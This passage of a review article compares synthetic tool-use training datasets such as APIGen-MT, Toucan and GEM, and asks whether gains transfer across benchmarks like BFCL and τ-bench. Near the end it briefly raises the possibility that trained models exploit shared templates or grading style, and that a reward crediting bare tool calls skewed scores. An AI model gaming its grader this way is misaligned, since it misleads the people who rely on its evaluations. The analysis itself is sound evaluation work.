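One entry printed in the paper asks the agent to update the dates in a company policy and add footnotes. The task is rated 4 for verifiability, but the agent used only one of the three intended tools, and the judge gave the attempt a 2 for completeness. For their experiments, Xu and colleagues chose about 119,000 trajectories with top ratings for question quality and realism, at least a 4 for completeness and conciseness, and full use of the intended tools, which excludes entries like this one. Verifiability isn't among the criteria they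 list for this subset.

The ratings have had little outside checking. Xu and colleagues compared Kimi-K2's ratings of 50 tasks with human annotators' ratings. Both judge models also rated some of their own output, which may have made them lenient.

### Checked results or a wide choice of tools

APIGen-MT has 28 programmed tools in two domains and a reference for every task. Toucan has far more variety and much weaker checks. The two filters also disagree about what counts as a flaw:

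| What the agent does | APIGen-MT | Toucan's training subset |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the wrong record | Discards the conversation | Discards it only if the judge notices |
| Reports a wrong figure | Discards it if the required figure is missing | Discards it only if the judge notices |
| Skips an expected lookup but gets the right result | Keeps it | Discards it |
| Gets an error from a tool and recovers | Keeps it | Discards it, if the program treats the error as a failed response |

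The last row matters because an agent can't learn to recover from errors that don't appear in its training data. Toucan's variety of tools also has a gap, because it excludes servers that require credentials, including those for Notion and GitHub.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, a different team from Toucan's, compared the two datasets by training the same Qwen3 models on each. They also tested their own dataset, GEM. The τ²-bench scores are averages of four attempts per task:

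| Training data | 8B: BFCL v3 multi-turn | 8B: τ² airline | 8B: τ² retail | 32B: BFCL v3 multi-turn | 32B: τ² airline | 32B: τ² retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 13.0% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 21.0% | 43.2% |
| APIGen-MT | 21.0% | 23.5% | 42.5% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Toucan | 21.9% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| GEM | 30.3% | 22.0% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

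APIGen-MT helped most with the airline tasks, as expected, because its data was built on the same airline. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it raised the smaller model's score by only three points and the larger model's by one. Much of the xLAM-2 models' lead on those tasks therefore probably comes from their other training data, although they also started from different models.

Training on Toucan lowered the smaller model's retail score by 12 points. This wasn't quite a fair test of Toucan, since Xu, Li and colleagues used a sample of 50,000 multi-turn conversations rather than the mixture Toucan's creators chose.

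GEM's results are the most surprising, because it has neither real tools nor a reference result. A language model, GLM-4.6, read texts that describe a procedure, such as how to claim a hospital reimbursement, and wrote each conversation in a single pass, including invented tool responses. Another model removed conversations with made-up arguments. Training on ten thousand of these conversations gave better scores than training on either of the other datasets in four of the six columns. The comparison comes from GEM's own paper, and a newer model wrote GEM's data, so the result doesn't prove that checking outcomes is unnecessary. It does suggest that long, varied conversations can make up for weaker checks in training, though not in a benchmark.

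### Better on one benchmark, worse on another

If BFCL and τ-bench measured the same ability, training that raised one score would normally raise the other. Toucan's makers published an experiment that tests this. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on Toucan's parts, adding one part at a time:

| Training data | BFCL v3 overall | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL irrelevance | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
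| None | 57.69% | 19.75% | 68.46% | 17.25% | 44.46% |
| Single-turn | 60.16% | 34.38% | 46.88% | 15.50% | 36.95% |
| + unsolvable tasks | 64.74% | 30.38% | 77.85% | 16.75% | 41.63% |
| + variations | 64.56% | 32.50% | 75.45% | 17.25% | 43.70% |
| + multi-turn | 65.09% | 35.25% | 75.96% | 22.00% | 48.48% |

The single-turn data raised the overall BFCL score but lowered both τ-bench scores. The score in the "irrelevance" column, which covers requests where the model should make no call, fell by more than 21 points. Every single-turn example contains a tool call, so the model may have learned that a call is always the right response. That would lower its τ-bench scores, because the agent there often has to ask a question or refuse. Adding the unsolvable tasks restored the irrelevance score and recovered more than half of the loss in retail.

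The τ-bench figures are consistent with eight attempts per task, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a 7.5-point drop. A second training run could still have produced a different result.

Training on single-turn data alone produced nearly all of the improvement on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, even though it made the model worse at τ-bench's conversations. Both benchmarks call these tasks multi-turn, but BFCL sends the user's messages in a fixed order regardless of what the agent writes, while in τ-bench the next message depends on what the agent asked.

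The full mixture raised scores on both benchmarks, but it didn't help on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the agent has to guide a user through repairs on their own phone. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.70% to 10.50% on these tasks. That drop is only seven of 114 tasks and could be chance, but the 14-billion-parameter model didn't improve and the 32-billion-parameter model lost a point. Toucan has no users with tools of their own, so it has no examples of this kind of help.

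Hu and colleagues found the reverse problem with training data containing many conversations in which the agent must look something up or ask before it acts. Training on it raised τ-bench, τ²-bench and overall BFCL scores for all five models, but four of them lost 6 to 13 points on BFCL's simplest user-contributed requests. The researchers suspect that the models had started to gather information when the test required an immediate call.

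They also retested models that other teams had trained for tool use:

| Model, about 8 billion parameters | τ²-bench, average of three domains | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this kind of training | 25.0% | 36% | 94% |
| Simia | 42.5% | 1% | 0% |
| MUA-RL | 25.8% | 30% | 0% |
| EnvFactory | 26.7% | 68% | 96% |
| Trajectory2Gym | 74.2% | 68% | 94% |

Simia, trained on synthetic conversations in τ-bench's retail and airline domains, improved on those domains in τ²-bench but almost completely lost the ability to pass BFCL's multi-turn tasks. EnvFactory's results were nearly the opposite. Simia's score of exactly zero on parallel calls seems to reflect a habit more than a lack of skill. τ-bench's policies tell the agent to make one call at a time, and a model that always does so will fail every request that needs several calls at once.

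These results compare finished models and don't come from controlled experiments. The τ²-bench averages rest on few tasks, with 20 in the airline domain and one attempt at each. Simia's fall from 20% to 15% in telecom, for instance, amounts to about two tasks. Chance can't explain a fall from 94% to 0%, however. Trajectory2Gym's strong results may not reflect transfer, because its training covered the tasks in τ-bench's airline test.

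Training on tool-calling data can lower a model's scores on some tests. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), models trained on Glaive, a dataset of mostly single calls, averaged 64.8% on the xLAM test, down from 73.7% before that training. Models trained on an even mixture of datasets reached 82.5% and were never more than five points behind the best specialized model. *ToolLoop* (2026) reports that all three trained models it compares did worse than their starting model at choosing tools to suit a user's profile, even though ToolLoop's own model had the best overall score.

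A tool-calling score combines several abilities and habits, including writing valid calls, knowing when not to call, asking for missing details and following a policy. Two benchmarks can rank models in much the same order because better models tend to be better at all of these, but the rankings can diverge once a developer trains a model for one of the benchmarks.

### Does tool-use training transfer?

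*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) tests frontier models for the same problem. It introduces MAVEN, a benchmark with 100 templates for maths and physics problems that the agent must solve with tools such as an equation solver. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, but only 33.5% on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks and 32% on MAVEN. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on MAVEN. The paper suggests that high scores on the older benchmarks may reflect overfitting.

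That goes further than the evidence allows. MAVEN forbids any calculation outside the tools and permits one tool call per response, so a model that can do the maths may still lose points for its method. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. The study involved no training, so it can't show what caused the gap. The paper also promotes a product from CoreThink, the company behind the paper, and that product ranks first on MAVEN. For six of the eight systems, the paper's comparison table lists the same scores on τ²-bench as on τ-bench, in both airline and retail, which looks like a copying error. The safer conclusion is that a model's rank on one tool-calling benchmark can be a poor guide to its rank on another.

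The best evidence that training can transfer comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office tasks. Successful attempts typically take 30 to 40 turns of tool calls across several MCP servers, and programs check the final state against a list of criteria. The model first imitated 3,000 good trajectories from Kimi K2.6, then learned by trial and error from those programs' scores.

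| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 reserved tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL v4 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The largest gain is in the first row, but Mehta and colleagues don't count it as evidence of transfer. The held-out tasks share their tools, templates and grading style with the training tasks, so a model that had learned to exploit any of these would also do well on the held-out tasks. The same objection applies to APIGen-MT and τ-bench.

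The gains on software tasks are more convincing because the training included no software tasks. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training. The share of attempts that included a formal test of the result rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. Checking work before declaring it finished is useful in both office work and coding, so this is a plausible reason for the transfer.

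This was one training run, and Mehta and colleagues give no margins of error. Toolathlon isn't a fully independent test, because the training tasks reused some of its servers and tool descriptions. On BFCL, scores rose for web search and memory, multi-turn tasks and user-contributed requests, but fell slightly for the older single-turn tasks and for hallucination. The reward may have contributed to the lower hallucination score, since it gave low-scoring attempts some credit just for making tool calls.

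Toucan also offers some support for transfer. Xu and colleagues report clear gains on MCP-Universe, even though most of its servers need the kind of setup that kept them out of Toucan. A stricter test would deliberately use different tools for training and testing. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for BFCL and ACEBench, another function-calling benchmark, with training tools that differ from the benchmarks' tools in schema and subject area.
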